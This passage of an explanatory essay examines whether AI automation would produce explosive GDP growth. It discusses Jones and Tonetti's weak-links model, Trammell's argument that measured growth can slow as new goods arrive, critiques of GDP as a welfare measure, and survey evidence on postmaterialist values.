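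The value used for *σ* has since fallen. A later version of the paper uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The version of Jones's essay in the Summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* seems to use the same value. According to Conversable Economist, Jones calculates there that replacing all cognitive labour, now taken to be half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. The formula gives that figure when *σ* is 0.2, whereas at 0.5 the same change would double GDP.

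### Automation since 1950

In the first half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti examine how much of the past growth in US private business productivity came from automation. Productivity here means output beyond what extra workers and equipment account for, and it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023.

In one sense, none of it did. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the machine becomes just as cheap, so at that moment it saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because the machine goes on improving and the worker mostly doesn't. Productivity growth is then

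baseline growth + machines' share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

For private business this is −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, or about 1.2% a year. The −0.1% is baseline growth, which covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that affects all tasks alike. Jones and Tonetti find such a small figure plausible. They suggest that a graduate today, without a computer, is probably not much better at inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950 was.

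Machines did about a third of all tasks in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but the machines doing the already automated tasks had improved at the rate they actually did, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Those machines would have become so good that their share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvements to them would have added almost nothing to productivity.

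This is the strongest historical result for the weak-link view. It suggests that most growth since 1950 came from automating more kinds of work, and very little from machines getting better at the work they already did. Living standards might still have risen without new automation, since engineers would presumably have looked for ways to help workers do the tasks they couldn't automate.

The result also depends on estimates from a chatbot, because no statistical agency records what fraction of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950. They then had it estimate what percentage of each task was automated in various years, and averaged the answers. One of the prompts about the car industry mistakenly refers to "the fraction of farms". From the averages,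 they calculated that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

If the true rate were half that, the gap between machines' and people's improvement would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, leaving little for automation to explain. In a draft from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They put the gap in that draft at 5 points or more and the lost growth at essentially 100%. In the March version, which has the 87% figure, they also warn that the numbers may change. The lost growth also depends on the choice of *σ*. It is 57% when *σ* is 0.1 and 134% when *σ* is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen.

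### A slow acceleration, and possibly an explosion

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve the machines, which take over more tasks in production and research. Output rises, some of it funds more research, and the cycle repeats. The same kind of feedback drives growth in the models of robots building robots, but here weak links slow it down.

Jones and Tonetti run a slow and a fast version of the model. In the slow version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950. In the fast version the gap is 9.5 points, as in the industry that makes computers and electronics, so in effect the whole economy starts to behave like that industry. People improve by 0.5% a year in both versions, a figure they chose by introspection.

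At each speed, the long-run outcome depends on how many tasks machines eventually take over.

| Tasks machines take over in the end | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| All | Growth explodes, after about two centuries | Growth explodes before 2060 |
| Nearly all, with the human share shrinking towards zero | Growth creeps up towards 19% a year | Growth explodes around 2060 |
| 97% | Growth rises, then falls towards 0.5% | Growth rises, then falls towards 0.5% |

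The date for full automation in the slow version comes from a February 2026 seminar, as summarised in Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The three slow outcomes are almost identical for most of this century. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without acceleration.

In the fast version, growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual rate, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti treat the two versions as extremes and expect the truth to be a mix of both. Even in the fast version, growth takes 40 years to explode, because a few tasks still done by humans hold it back until near the end.

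In the middle row, whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback. This number does the same job as *r* in the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, so growth explodes if it is above 1. It is 0.95 in the slow version and 2.06 in the fast one. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for it:

(0.5 + 1.43*x*) ÷ 3

Here *x* is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The feedback reaches 1 when *x* is 1.75, and the estimate from ChatGPT's answers is 1.7. The slow version is almost exactly on the line between growth that levels off and growth that explodes, and no survey of past automation could be precise enough to show which side the economy is on. If the feedback were 0.90 instead of 0.95, growth would level off at 9% rather than 19%. This hardly matters for anyone alive today, because an economy so close to the line takes generations to get anywhere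 near its long-run rate.

Newer simulations show slightly faster growth in both versions. In Jones's slides, growth in the slow one rises from 2% to 3% over several decades. The fast one now assumes that Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, applies to machines everywhere, and growth reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor, discussing the same scenario in the later version of the paper, dates the 13% rate to 2040. That rate is still less than half the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but more than six times the average American growth rate.

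### How quickly machines could take over

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, while Jones and Tonetti's slow version implies no such growth before the 2040s at the earliest. The disagreement is mostly about robots. If a robot could do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, most of the remaining weak links would not be human, and people's slow improvement would no longer hold growth down.

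Bayesian Investor supports an early date by pointing to the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which the evaluation group METR has found to be rising fast. It also argues that AI changed about a decade ago, when what a system learned on one task began to help it with others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. The extension from computer tasks to physical ones is weaker, because it assumes that robot hardware is now an ordinary engineering problem.

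Jones's favourite examples are technologies that took longer than people expected. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and someone who can do the rest is now worth more. But this applies only while AI can't do the whole job. Jones expects drivers' wages to fall once AI can do all of their work.

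Coey objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks because, as Jones himself points out, improving weak links brings high returns. The Baumol effect that slows growth therefore also raises the reward for automating the slow tasks, and the model leaves this out. Coey also objects that the model does not separately include AI that improves AI, or machines that make people better at the tasks they keep.

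Coey also suggests adding to the model a stock of digital workers that grows as companies invest in it. This would affect when growth explodes more than whether it does, because growth already explodes in Jones and Tonetti's full-automation case, where machines can do everything people do. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build, and until somebody builds them, it is hard to say whether they would bring the explosion forward by five years or by fifty.

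Experts seem to disagree more about AI's economic effects than about how fast it will advance. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Two people could expect human-level AI on the same date and still forecast very different growth if one of them thought the last few tasks would be hard to automate.

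### Whether any task stays human

Jones and Tonetti suggest several jobs that people will probably still do for decades, including helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate deal. Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these jobs that the economy needs for growth. People may continue to play professional sport, but companies don't need it to build power stations and chip factories.

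That reply works for physical production, but care and teaching still hold down growth in real GDP if people spend most of their income on them, whether or not chip factories need them.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as many small tasks, with technology automating more and more complex ones. If task complexity has no limit, and enough of the work consists of very complex tasks, people always have something left to do and wages may rise forever. If complexity has a limit, machines eventually reach it. The record of past automation can't settle which is true. Jones and Tonetti fit the same history to all three of their outcomes, which differ only in what happens to the last few tasks, and they chose the 3% that stays human only as an illustration.

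Some tasks may still hold growth down after machines have replaced human labour. Aghion and his co-authors describe a superintelligence that becomes infinitely good at some tasks but can do little about the rest. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how much better they can get. Research may also have limits if the easiest discoveries come first. AI may solve a problem with the fishermen, Aghion and his co-authors write, "but it would not change what is in the pond." Bayesian Investor also expects energy to be among the bottlenecks that remain after full automation. Full automation removes the limit that people set on growth, but the economy would then grow only as fast as machines could improve at their weakest tasks.

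## The case that measured growth can slow while technology accelerates

Trammell argues that growth in real GDP might fall even if machines could do every task better than people. The machines would make far more of what people already buy, but also things that nobody could make before. If people moved their spending to the new goods, and the supply of those goods grew slowly, average growth would drop while people became better off. The goods holding growth back would be whatever the machines had most recently learned to make. In an October 2025 interview with Epoch AI, Trammell called this "Baumol after full automation".

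### An example with two goods

Trammell worked through a simple case in 2025. People get utility, the economists' word for satisfaction, from an old good and later from a new one as well:

utility = ln(*old*) + *new*

Here *old* and *new* are the quantities of each good that a person has, and ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of the old good adds the same amount of utility, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Each unit of the new good adds one point of utility, however much of it a person already has.

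At first only the old good exists, and its output grows by 2% a year. In year 0, when output reaches one unit per person, engineers automate all production. The same advance lets them make the new good at the same cost per unit as the old one. For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30% a year, compounded continuously. By year 14, the economy can make about 67 times as much as in year 0.

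An extra unit of the old good adds 1 ÷ *old* to utility, while an extra unit of the new good adds 1. Once people have one unit of the old good, they therefore gain more from the new one and put all the extra capacity into it. By year 14 they have 1 unit of the old good and 66 of the new. The two prices are still equal, so the old good accounts for 1/67 of spending.

Progress then changes direction. Productivity in the old good starts to grow by 100% a year, and productivity in the new good stops growing. Whenever the quantity of the old good doubles, an extra unit is worth half as much to people but also costs half as much. They have no reason to change how they divide their spending, and the old good's share stays at 1/67. Real GDP growth is

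(1/67) × 100% + (66/67) × 0% = 1.5%

| Period | Growth in the old good | GDP growth | GDP growth if nobody had invented the new good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| After year 14 | 100% | 1.5% | 100% |

GDP eventually grows more slowly than it did before automation. By year 24 it is about 77 times its level in year 0. Without the new good it would be about 1.5 million times that level, yet people would be much worse off. They would have 1.5 million units of the old good, worth 14 points of utility, instead of 22,000 units of the old good and 66 of the new, together worth 76 points.

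If growth in the old good rose to 200% a year, GDP growth would rise to 3%. GDP growth could therefore still accelerate, but at one 67th of the pace. It would stop accelerating if the utility of the old good approached a ceiling quickly enough, because the good's share of spending would then shrink faster than its growth rate rose. GDP growth would fall towards zero even as output of the old good approached infinity.

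The low growth figure depends on the new good's productivity staying constant after year 14. If that productivity had grown by 10% a year, GDP would have grown by at least 10% a year. The example shows that full automation can end in slow measured growth, but not how likely that is.

### When GDP does track utility

Trammell regards GDP's omission of things like home cooking and free software as a measurement problem that statisticians could in principle fix. The deeper problem is that a single number can't always summarise changes in the quantities of many goods, though it can if everybody has the same unchanging, homothetic tastes.

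When tastes are homothetic, economists can describe them with a function *U* that doubles when the quantity of every good doubles, triples when every quantity triples, and so on. The function only ranks collections of goods, so doubling *U* doesn't mean people are twice as happy. Someone with twice the budget buys twice as much of everything, so rich and poor people spend the same share of their budgets on each good.

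Real GDP growth then equals the growth of *U*, for the following reason. Shoppers buy each good up to the point where its price is in proportion to what one more unit adds to *U*. Call that addition *U*ᵢ for good *i*, and the quantity *x*ᵢ. The good's spending share is *U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ divided by the sum of the same product over all goods. For functions of this kind, a theorem of Euler's says that the sum is simply *U*. Growth weighted by spending shares is therefore

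*g* = (*U*₁*x*₁*g*₁ + *U*₂*x*₂*g*₂ + …) ÷ *U*

The part in brackets is the speed at which *U* is rising, so *g* is its percentage growth rate.

Suppose that *U* is the square root of the product of food and concerts. People always spend half their money on each. If the amount of food quadruples, *U* doubles, and so does real GDP. If concerts then quadruple, *U* and real GDP both double again. The result is the same if concerts grow first, because *U* depends only on what people have at the end.

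Real tastes are different, since a starving person spends nearly all their money on food and a billionaire almost none. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell imagined a Mongol economy that produced only horses. Any index that doubles when the number of horses doubles must grow without limit if the herd does. But no number of horses would give a herder a life as good as that of a middle-class American today, whose consumption is finite. James Pethokoukis (2026), in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, quotes a similar example from a paper by Trammell and Charles Jones. Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure now.

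### Food and string quartets

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses two goods to show how far GDP and utility can diverge. Food exists from the start, and its supply grows by 5% a year. String quartets come later, and their supply grows by 1% a year. The utility of each good has a ceiling, because there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy apples or quartets in a day. The simplest version of the paper's formula gives *c* ÷ (1 + *c*) points of utility for *c* units of a good. One unit gives 0.5 points, ten units give 0.91, and an infinite supply gives 1.

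These tastes aren't homothetic. A person would rather have one unit of food and no quartets (0.5 points) than a tenth of a unit of each (0.18 points). If both bundles are 100 times larger, the preference reverses, and the person would rather have ten units of each (1.82 points) than 100 units of food alone (0.99 points).

Suppose people have ten units of each good when measurement begins and divide their spending equally between food and string quartets, so that GDP grows by 3% a year. As food becomes abundant, an extra unit of it loses value faster than an extra quartet does, so spending moves to quartets. Growth falls to about 1.5% after 50 years and 1.1% after a century. If nobody had invented the string quartet, people would have had the same amount of food and no music, but GDP would have grown by 5% a year throughout and would eventually have been larger by any given factor.

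A stranger problem is path dependence. Measured GDP depends on the order of events as well as on where the economy starts and finishes. Take an economy with 10 units of food and no quartets. In one history, food increases to 100 units. In another, musicians first introduce quartets, then food increases to 100 units, and then the quartets disappear. With the formula above and perfect measurement at every moment, GDP in the second history changes as follows.

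| Stage | Food | Quartets | Utility | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 0.91 | 100 |
| Quartets arrive | 10 | 10 | 1.82 | about 4,600 |
| Food increases | 100 | 10 | 1.90 | about 8,700 |
| Quartets disappear | 100 | 0 | 0.99 | about 10 |

Real GDP rises from 100 to 1,000 in the history without quartets but falls by nine tenths in the history with them, even though both histories begin with the same goods and end with the same goods. The results differ because the weights change. In the history with quartets, most of the growth in food came while quartets dominated spending, so it counted for little. The quartets then disappeared when food was so abundant that people cared about quartets even more than when they arrived, so their loss subtracted more than their arrival had added.

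Measured growth can depend just as much on the order of inventions, even in an economy that never forgets a good it has invented. Trammell asked Epoch AI's listeners to imagine a second United States, physically identical to the real one in both 1950 and 2025. In between, the iPhone arrived in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006, and wealth passed through different hands. Unless everyone has the same unchanging homothetic tastes, one could get any figure for real growth over the 75 years by choosing a suitable history of this kind. The interviewer, Anson Ho, pointed out that physicists also find some path-dependent quantities useful, such as the work done in moving an object. That is a fair defense of calling real GDP a quantity, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use GDP to compare living standards. Trammell and Jones would rather infer living standards from what people pay to reduce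 their risk of death.

### Why GDP usually looks reliable

If GDP is such a poor measure of welfare, it is surprising that people in high-GDP countries live so much better than people in low-GDP ones. Trammell explains this with a longer list of goods. Food output grows by 5% a year, string quartets by 5/2%, haircuts by 5/3%, and so on. The only uncertainty about the future is how many of these goods people will invent. If they invent *n* goods, long-run GDP growth is 5/*n* percent, so each extra good slows growth even though it makes people better off. Growth is 5% with food alone and 1% with five goods.

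GDP and prosperity would still be correlated in this world. At any one time, all countries have access to the same kinds of goods, and those with higher GDP can afford more of each. A bad harvest or a recession lowers both GDP and living standards, and over centuries both rise. But these comparisons are all between places or dates within one history, so a statistician could not use them to tell whether a future with faster growth would be better than one with slower growth.

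In the list, output of later inventions grows more slowly, but that isn't true of many real inventions. Output of semiconductors, for example, has grown much faster than output of concerts. Trammell gives two reasons why a wider range of goods might still slow growth. First, if a fixed number of researchers have five goods to improve instead of one, each good gets a fifth of their attention. Some economists use this dilution to explain why growth has not accelerated even though the number of researchers has risen so much. Second, companies often learn to make a product cheaply by making a lot of it, and they make new products in small quantities at first.

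The point about researchers holds only if work on one good doesn't help with the others, which is hard to believe about research on general-purpose machines. An AI system that got better at designing robots would presumably get better at designing most other things. The point about learning seems stronger, though digital workers might get through the early stages of learning very quickly.

### When every good becomes free

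In Trammell's most extreme model, there is an infinite sequence of goods, and each has its own singularity. Productivity in each good grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity on a particular date, after which the good is free and people have as much of it as they like. Each good reaches that point slightly later than the one before it. People get the same utility from each good, up to a maximum of one point.

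Trammell compares the goods to books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they want for free. If readers wanted only old stories, their consumption would already have exploded. But they spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

In the model, the price of a good equals the number of years left until it becomes free. People have a fixed budget and start buying each good one year before it becomes free. With *i* years to go, they buy −ln(*i*) units, a quantity that rises as the price falls. Spending on the good is price times quantity, or −*i* ln(*i*), which is small at both ends of the year and largest in between. The quantity grows at a rate of 1 ÷ (−*i* ln(*i*)), the reciprocal of spending.

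| Years until the good is free | Units bought | Spending (average = 1) | Growth rate of the quantity | Spending × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434% | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,171% | 400% |

The last column is the same for every good at every moment, so GDP growth stays at 400% a year even though productivity in every good accelerates towards infinity. By the time the quantity of a good explodes, people have almost stopped spending money on it.

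The 400% figure comes from choosing a year as the unit of time. If goods took a century to go from first sale to free, GDP would grow by 4% a year, still without acceleration. Both results assume that new goods arrive at a constant pace, so that utility rises by the same amount every year. If machines cut the cycle from a century to a year, growth would rise from 4% to 400%. In this model, explosive progress in existing goods need not raise GDP growth, but introducing new goods faster would.

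If robots could do everything people do at 100 times the speed, they could get through the next thousand years of inventions in ten. Trammell calls this a powerful argument for faster growth but sees two gaps in it. Some steps in developing technology may have to happen one after another, however many robots are available. Robots could also change what gets invented as well as how soon, and many new products could raise prosperity while slowing growth.

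The history of spending gives the model some support. Trammell cites work by the economist James Bessen on industries such as textiles, steel and cars, whose share of the economy grew as their products became cheaper, then shrank once people had nearly enough of them. But Trammell told Epoch AI that he had not studied this rise and fall quantitatively, and three large industries can't show that the whole economy follows the same pattern.

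If it does, it might help explain why growth stopped accelerating after the late nineteenth century. Trammell tentatively suggests that before birth rates fell, growth mostly meant more copies of one object, the human body. Afterwards it depended on new kinds of goods for each person, and spending could keep moving on from whatever had become plentiful. Davidson favoured a different explanation, in which growth levelled off because extra output no longer produced extra people to have ideas. The two explanations are compatible but give different forecasts. On Davidson's account, robots that multiply and do research should restart the acceleration, while on Trammell's they might only shift people's spending to newer kinds of goods.

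### Steady growth from a steady flow of goods

In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2023), the economist Ryo Horii reached a similar result from a different starting point. Most theories of long-run growth explain a constant growth rate by assuming that each discovery makes later ones easier by exactly the right amount. In the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, this means *r* is exactly 1, the boundary between fading and explosive growth. Studies of individual industries mostly find that *r* is well below 1. Horii shows that measured growth can go on forever even if *r* is 0, with a constant population and the same number of new goods every year.

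Statisticians calculate the level of real GDP by chain weighting, which links yearly growth rates. A smooth exponential curve in real GDP therefore shows only that those rates have been fairly steady. The goods produced may be completely different at the two ends of the curve.

Horii finds that steady growth needs three conditions. New goods must keep arriving, each good must get cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and very old goods must not take up too much of people's spending. Suppose one new good arrives every 20 years. While it is new, it takes 8% of spending and its output grows 25% a year. Its output then stays constant, and nothing else grows. GDP grows 0.08 × 25%, or 2%, every year. After a century, people have five new goods and the same amount of everything they had before, and real GDP is about seven times as high.

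Horii argues that the sevenfold rise is real, because people value new goods a great deal. In the theory, their gain is the extra money that would have made them equally well off with the earlier goods and prices. If no sum would persuade a person to live 200 years ago, without modern medicine, the gain over those two centuries is infinite by this measure. Horii concludes that real GDP tends to understate the gains from new goods. Horii views GDP more favorably than Trammell does, but the consequence for the singularity is the same. Nobody can infer the speed of technical progress from the GDP curve, because a constant growth rate is compatible with very different changes in the underlying technologies.

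### Would a leap in technology show up?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, applied this thought to forecasts about AI. He came to think that GDP's smooth rise through many technical revolutions shows almost nothing. Some people argue from it that the effects of AI will be smooth too, and Wentworth had previously found that argument fairly persuasive.

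US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960. Wentworth felt that this was far too little, since a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times an average income in 1960, if it could have been made at all. The figure is so low because goods count for less in real GDP as they get cheaper. Suppose people start by spending equal amounts on apples and brass, and brass then becomes ten times cheaper and five times more plentiful. Output triples at the old prices but rises by only 36% at the new ones, so statisticians who use recent prices will record much less growth. Wentworth concludes that real GDP mainly measures growth in the goods that technology has changed least, and that it would look smooth even after a huge jump in AI.

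This claim is too strong for countries that chain their figures. The United States calculates growth at both sets of prices and takes the geometric average, so output in the example would double. Wentworth acknowledges that the US uses chaining and that, under this method, rapid growth in one industry raises GDP growth for a few years, until that industry's prices have fallen far enough. A sudden advance in AI might then appear as a burst of growth that fades. The burst would be easy to see if the advance affected many industries at once.

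In the comments on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, readers also questioned whether growth since 1960 should have been a hundredfold. A rich businessman in 1960 might have traded a hundred houses for one iPhone, but nobody could have sold a hundred iPhones at that price. Another reader gave the example of wine from 2058, which is impossible to buy now and will be cheap then. This enormous fall in price will hardly make the world unrecognisable, so real GDP correctly gives it almost no weight. The same reader noted that if people always spend fixed shares of their income on each good, as in the food and concerts example above, GDP follows utility exactly however far prices fall.

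Wentworth agreed that old prices exaggerate the gain, but replied that the essay was about what can be learned from a GDP curve, and that the curve would look much the same with or without a revolution in electronics. That last claim holds only where the price of a good falls faster than people increase their use of it. If people buy vastly more machine intelligence as it gets cheaper, it will keep its share of spending and the change will show up in GDP. If they soon have enough, GDP growth will fall back. A smooth curve is therefore poor evidence about the technology, because it could come from slow progress or from fast progress in things people already have plenty of.

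### Whether this is only the Baumol effect

One critic of Trammell's two-good example replied that it shows the familiar Baumol effect, in which slow-growing goods pull down the average, and has little to do with automation. The result comes from the utility function, in which the old good loses its appeal and the new one never does. Spending would have drifted towards the new good as soon as people could make any of it, with or without robots. Automation normally lets people produce more cheaply something they could already produce in small amounts, so the past should be a reasonable guide to how spending will respond. On this view, growth would slow after a singularity only if people's wants turned out to be very peculiar. Some people would surely like a planet-sized computer or a settlement in another galaxy, and as long as enough of them do, demand for output has no obvious limit.

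Trammell accepts that the effect is a kind of Baumol effect. The usual version requires a good that buyers badly want and only people can make, and sceptics can reply that few goods fit this description. Trammell's version needs no such good, so it still applies under full automation. He also argues that the timing need not be a coincidence, because the technology that automates existing production is likely to be the same technology that makes new goods possible. The new, slow-growing goods could well arrive just when production of the old ones speeds up. The economy would also soon be so much larger that people's tastes could change at any point during that growth.

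The objection that the utility function is odd applies more to the two-good example than to the model in which every good becomes free. In that model, people have the same tastes for every good and productivity explodes in the same way for each, yet GDP growth is still constant. The model does put a ceiling on the utility of each good, which a critic could also object to. But for most ordinary goods a ceiling is more plausible than endless appetite, and the planet-sized computer looks like the special case.

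The critic is right that the outcome depends on tastes, so the size of the effect is very hard to predict. Growth of 30% a year for 25 years would make the economy about 700 times larger, and nobody knows what people would want then. Trammell concedes he would be surprised if new goods alone cancelled out the boost from automation. Output of new goods could also grow faster than average and raise GDP growth further. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell said the effect might hide the change for a while, but it would be "pretty weird" if it kept growth as low as today's indefinitely.

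### Even odds on a tenfold rise

In August 2026 Trammell estimated how fast GDP could grow with homothetic tastes and full automation. Growth would then depend on how fast robots could build more robots, as in the models of an economy without workers. Trammell's rough guide to the maximum is the octopus, since some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. Robots with a long and specialised supply chain might multiply faster, because an octopus egg has to build the whole animal by itself. If people reinvested a reasonable share of output, GDP growth would peak at one to ten million times its present rate. Octopuses never keep this up because they run out of food and space, and robots would need materials and energy too. Trammell nevertheless treats the figure as a natural central case for a fully automated world.

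If machines can do everything, Trammell estimates a 50% chance that growth peaks at between ten times and a trillion times today's rate, and a 25% chance that it peaks below ten times. The range is so wide partly because new goods could change what people buy, making economic growth far slower or far faster than growth in the number of robots. International regulation and slow adoption could also delay the growth explosion by two or three decades.

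Trammell also sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently hold GDP back before growth has risen tenfold. The candidates include natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, some aspects of government and the human touch. Adding the two routes to slow growth gives

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

There is thus about an even chance that GDP growth never exceeds ten times its present rate, roughly the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Ten months earlier, Trammell had told Epoch AI that growth would more likely than not reach that level within about five decades, and gave even odds that it would go much higher. The two statements are close, although the later one is slightly less favourable to explosive growth.

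These are the judgments of one economist, Trammell, who warns that he is better at coming up with ideas than at weighing them. The width of his range is more informative than its midpoint. Someone who shares his uncertainty about tastes can't use fast technical progress to predict fast GDP growth, or slow GDP growth to rule out fast technical progress. Some of the listed bottlenecks would disappear if governments banned renting beaches and selling artefacts. Measured growth could then explode because the statistics would no longer include these scarce goods, even though people would be worse off.

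## The case that people may stop wanting more goods

In Trammell's models, people who have plenty of the old goods move their spending to new ones. People in reality might instead decide they have enough. In this postmaterialist scenario, technology keeps advancing, but people take the benefit as leisure, time with friends and family, or a deliberately simple life. Output levels off or falls because people prefer it that way, unlike in a slump.

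### Using better machines less

Output equals output per hour multiplied by hours of use, meaning the hours for which people and their machines work. If output per hour rises by 5% a year while hours of use fall by 7%, output changes each year by a factor of

1.05 × 0.93 = 0.977

which is a fall of a little over 2%.

| Year | Output per hour | Hours of use | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
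| 10 | 163 | 48 | 79 |
| 20 | 265 | 23 | 62 |

GDP doesn't count leisure, so it would show only the decline, even if people were delighted with the exchange.

For output to fall like this, people have to want less than before. Someone who wants a fixed amount of something, such as enough light to read by, cuts hours of use as productivity rises, and output stays level. At 5% productivity growth, that means cutting hours by just under 5% a year. If productivity doubled every year, hours would have to halve every year, and after a decade the machines would run for less than a thousandth of their original time. These cuts would take no effort if people's wants had stopped growing, but if they depended on willpower, they would get harder as the technology improved.

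### Keynes and the 15-hour week

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known forecast of this kind in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He expected living standards in the advanced countries to be four to eight times higher within a century. By then, he thought, people would have satisfied their basic needs and would share the remaining work in a 15-hour week. Keynes made an exception for the desire to feel superior to other people, which he thought might have no limit.

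Keynes was right about income. Output per person has risen more than fourfold since 1930 in Britain and at least sixfold in the United States. But working hours have fallen much less than he predicted. The average American worked about 2,300 hours a year in 1929 and works about 1,800 now, or 35 a week. In Germany, the average has fallen from about 41 hours a week to 26, a little over halfway to Keynes's figure of 15, partly because so many Germans work part-time. At today's productivity, an American working 15 hours a week could have at least two and a half times the average income of 1930, but few people choose that.

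One reason Keynes was wrong about working hours is that a pay rise has two opposing effects. It lets people afford more time off, but it also raises the cost of each hour off, because they give up more pay. Full automation would remove the second effect, since nobody's income would depend on their hours, so his mistake is weak evidence about a world in which machines do all the work. It is better evidence about goods, because incomes rose by as much as he thought would be enough and people still went on buying more.

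### What Inglehart's surveys found

Surveys offer a more direct test of whether people lose interest in material things as they get richer. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart (2008) reviewed 35 years of them in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*. His scarcity hypothesis holds that people care most about their most pressing needs, so those who can take survival for granted care less about income and safety and more about belonging, self-expression and quality of life. His socialisation hypothesis holds that people form their basic values while growing up and mostly keep them, so a society's values change slowly, as younger generations replace older ones.

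In the short version of the survey, people choose two goals from a list of four: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions, and protecting free speech. Those who choose order and prices count as materialists, those who choose the other two count as postmaterialists, and everyone else counts as mixed.

In six West European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or over, while postmaterialists were slightly ahead among people under about 25. Inglehart followed each generation through later surveys and found that none became more materialist with age, although high inflation made everyone more materialist for a while. As the older generations died, the balance in these countries shifted from four materialists for every postmaterialist in the early 1970s to slightly more postmaterialists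 than materialists by 2006. In the United States, it shifted from 3 to 1 in favor of materialists to 2 to 1 in favor of postmaterialists over the same period.

The shift had nearly stopped by then. Europeans born between 1966 and 1985 were no more postmaterialist than those born in the twenty years before them. Inglehart blamed growing inequality, cuts in welfare and high youth unemployment, which had stopped people from feeling more secure even as the economy grew. If he is right, a singularity that made a few people very rich and everyone else anxious about their income would not produce a postmaterialist society.

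Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, doubted that childhood security explains the answers at all. They analysed surveys from eight West European countries between 1973 and 1984. Once they allowed for education and the state of the economy at the time of each survey, economic conditions during a person's youth made no significant difference. Younger people scored higher because they had spent longer in education. Duch and Taylor also cite evidence that postmaterialism sometimes rises with unemployment, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This may be because the list of goals mentions prices but not jobs.

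Researchers also found many postmaterialists in the Soviet Union in 1990, despite its poor economy. Inglehart answered that communist governments had provided security through stable jobs, low rents and cheap food. Duch and Taylor objected that if security can be defined this broadly, no result could prove the theory wrong. Inglehart's later figures show 28 materialists for every postmaterialist in Russia. That could be because Russians had lost their security, or because people's answers depend on conditions at the time.

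This dispute affects how soon a growth explosion could slow because people's wants are satisfied. If people form their values in youth, the first generation to grow up in abundance would reach adulthood 15 or 20 years after the explosion began. At 30% growth a year, output would by then be 50 to 190 times its starting level. If current conditions matter more, values could change within a few years, but they could change back just as quickly.

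A bigger problem is that the survey measures political goals rather than how much people want to buy. Someone who ranks free speech above stable prices will not necessarily buy less. Consumption per American more than doubled while postmaterialists overtook materialists. A broader set of questions is more relevant. In countries with many postmaterialists, people also tend to care more about leisure and friends, and to put satisfying work ahead of a good income. They are also less keen to see more emphasis on developing technology, so a postmaterialist society might slow technology down as well as output.

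### Whether such values slow growth

Comparisons between countries give mixed results on whether people's values affect growth. *Cultural values predict subsequent economic growth* covers more than 70 countries and reports that economies later grew faster where people valued thrift more than leisure and good relationships. *National Values And Economic Growth* (2005) finds that values linked to success in the market have no significant effect on growth. Jordaan and Dima (2020), in *Post Materialism and Comparative Economic Development*, found that postmaterialism directly held development back, but that it also went with more personal freedom, sounder regulation and less corruption, and the benefit from these outweighed the direct harm.

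These comparisons all come from economies that depend on human work. If machines did the work, people's preference for leisure would no longer limit output, though low saving still could.

### Robot owners who have enough

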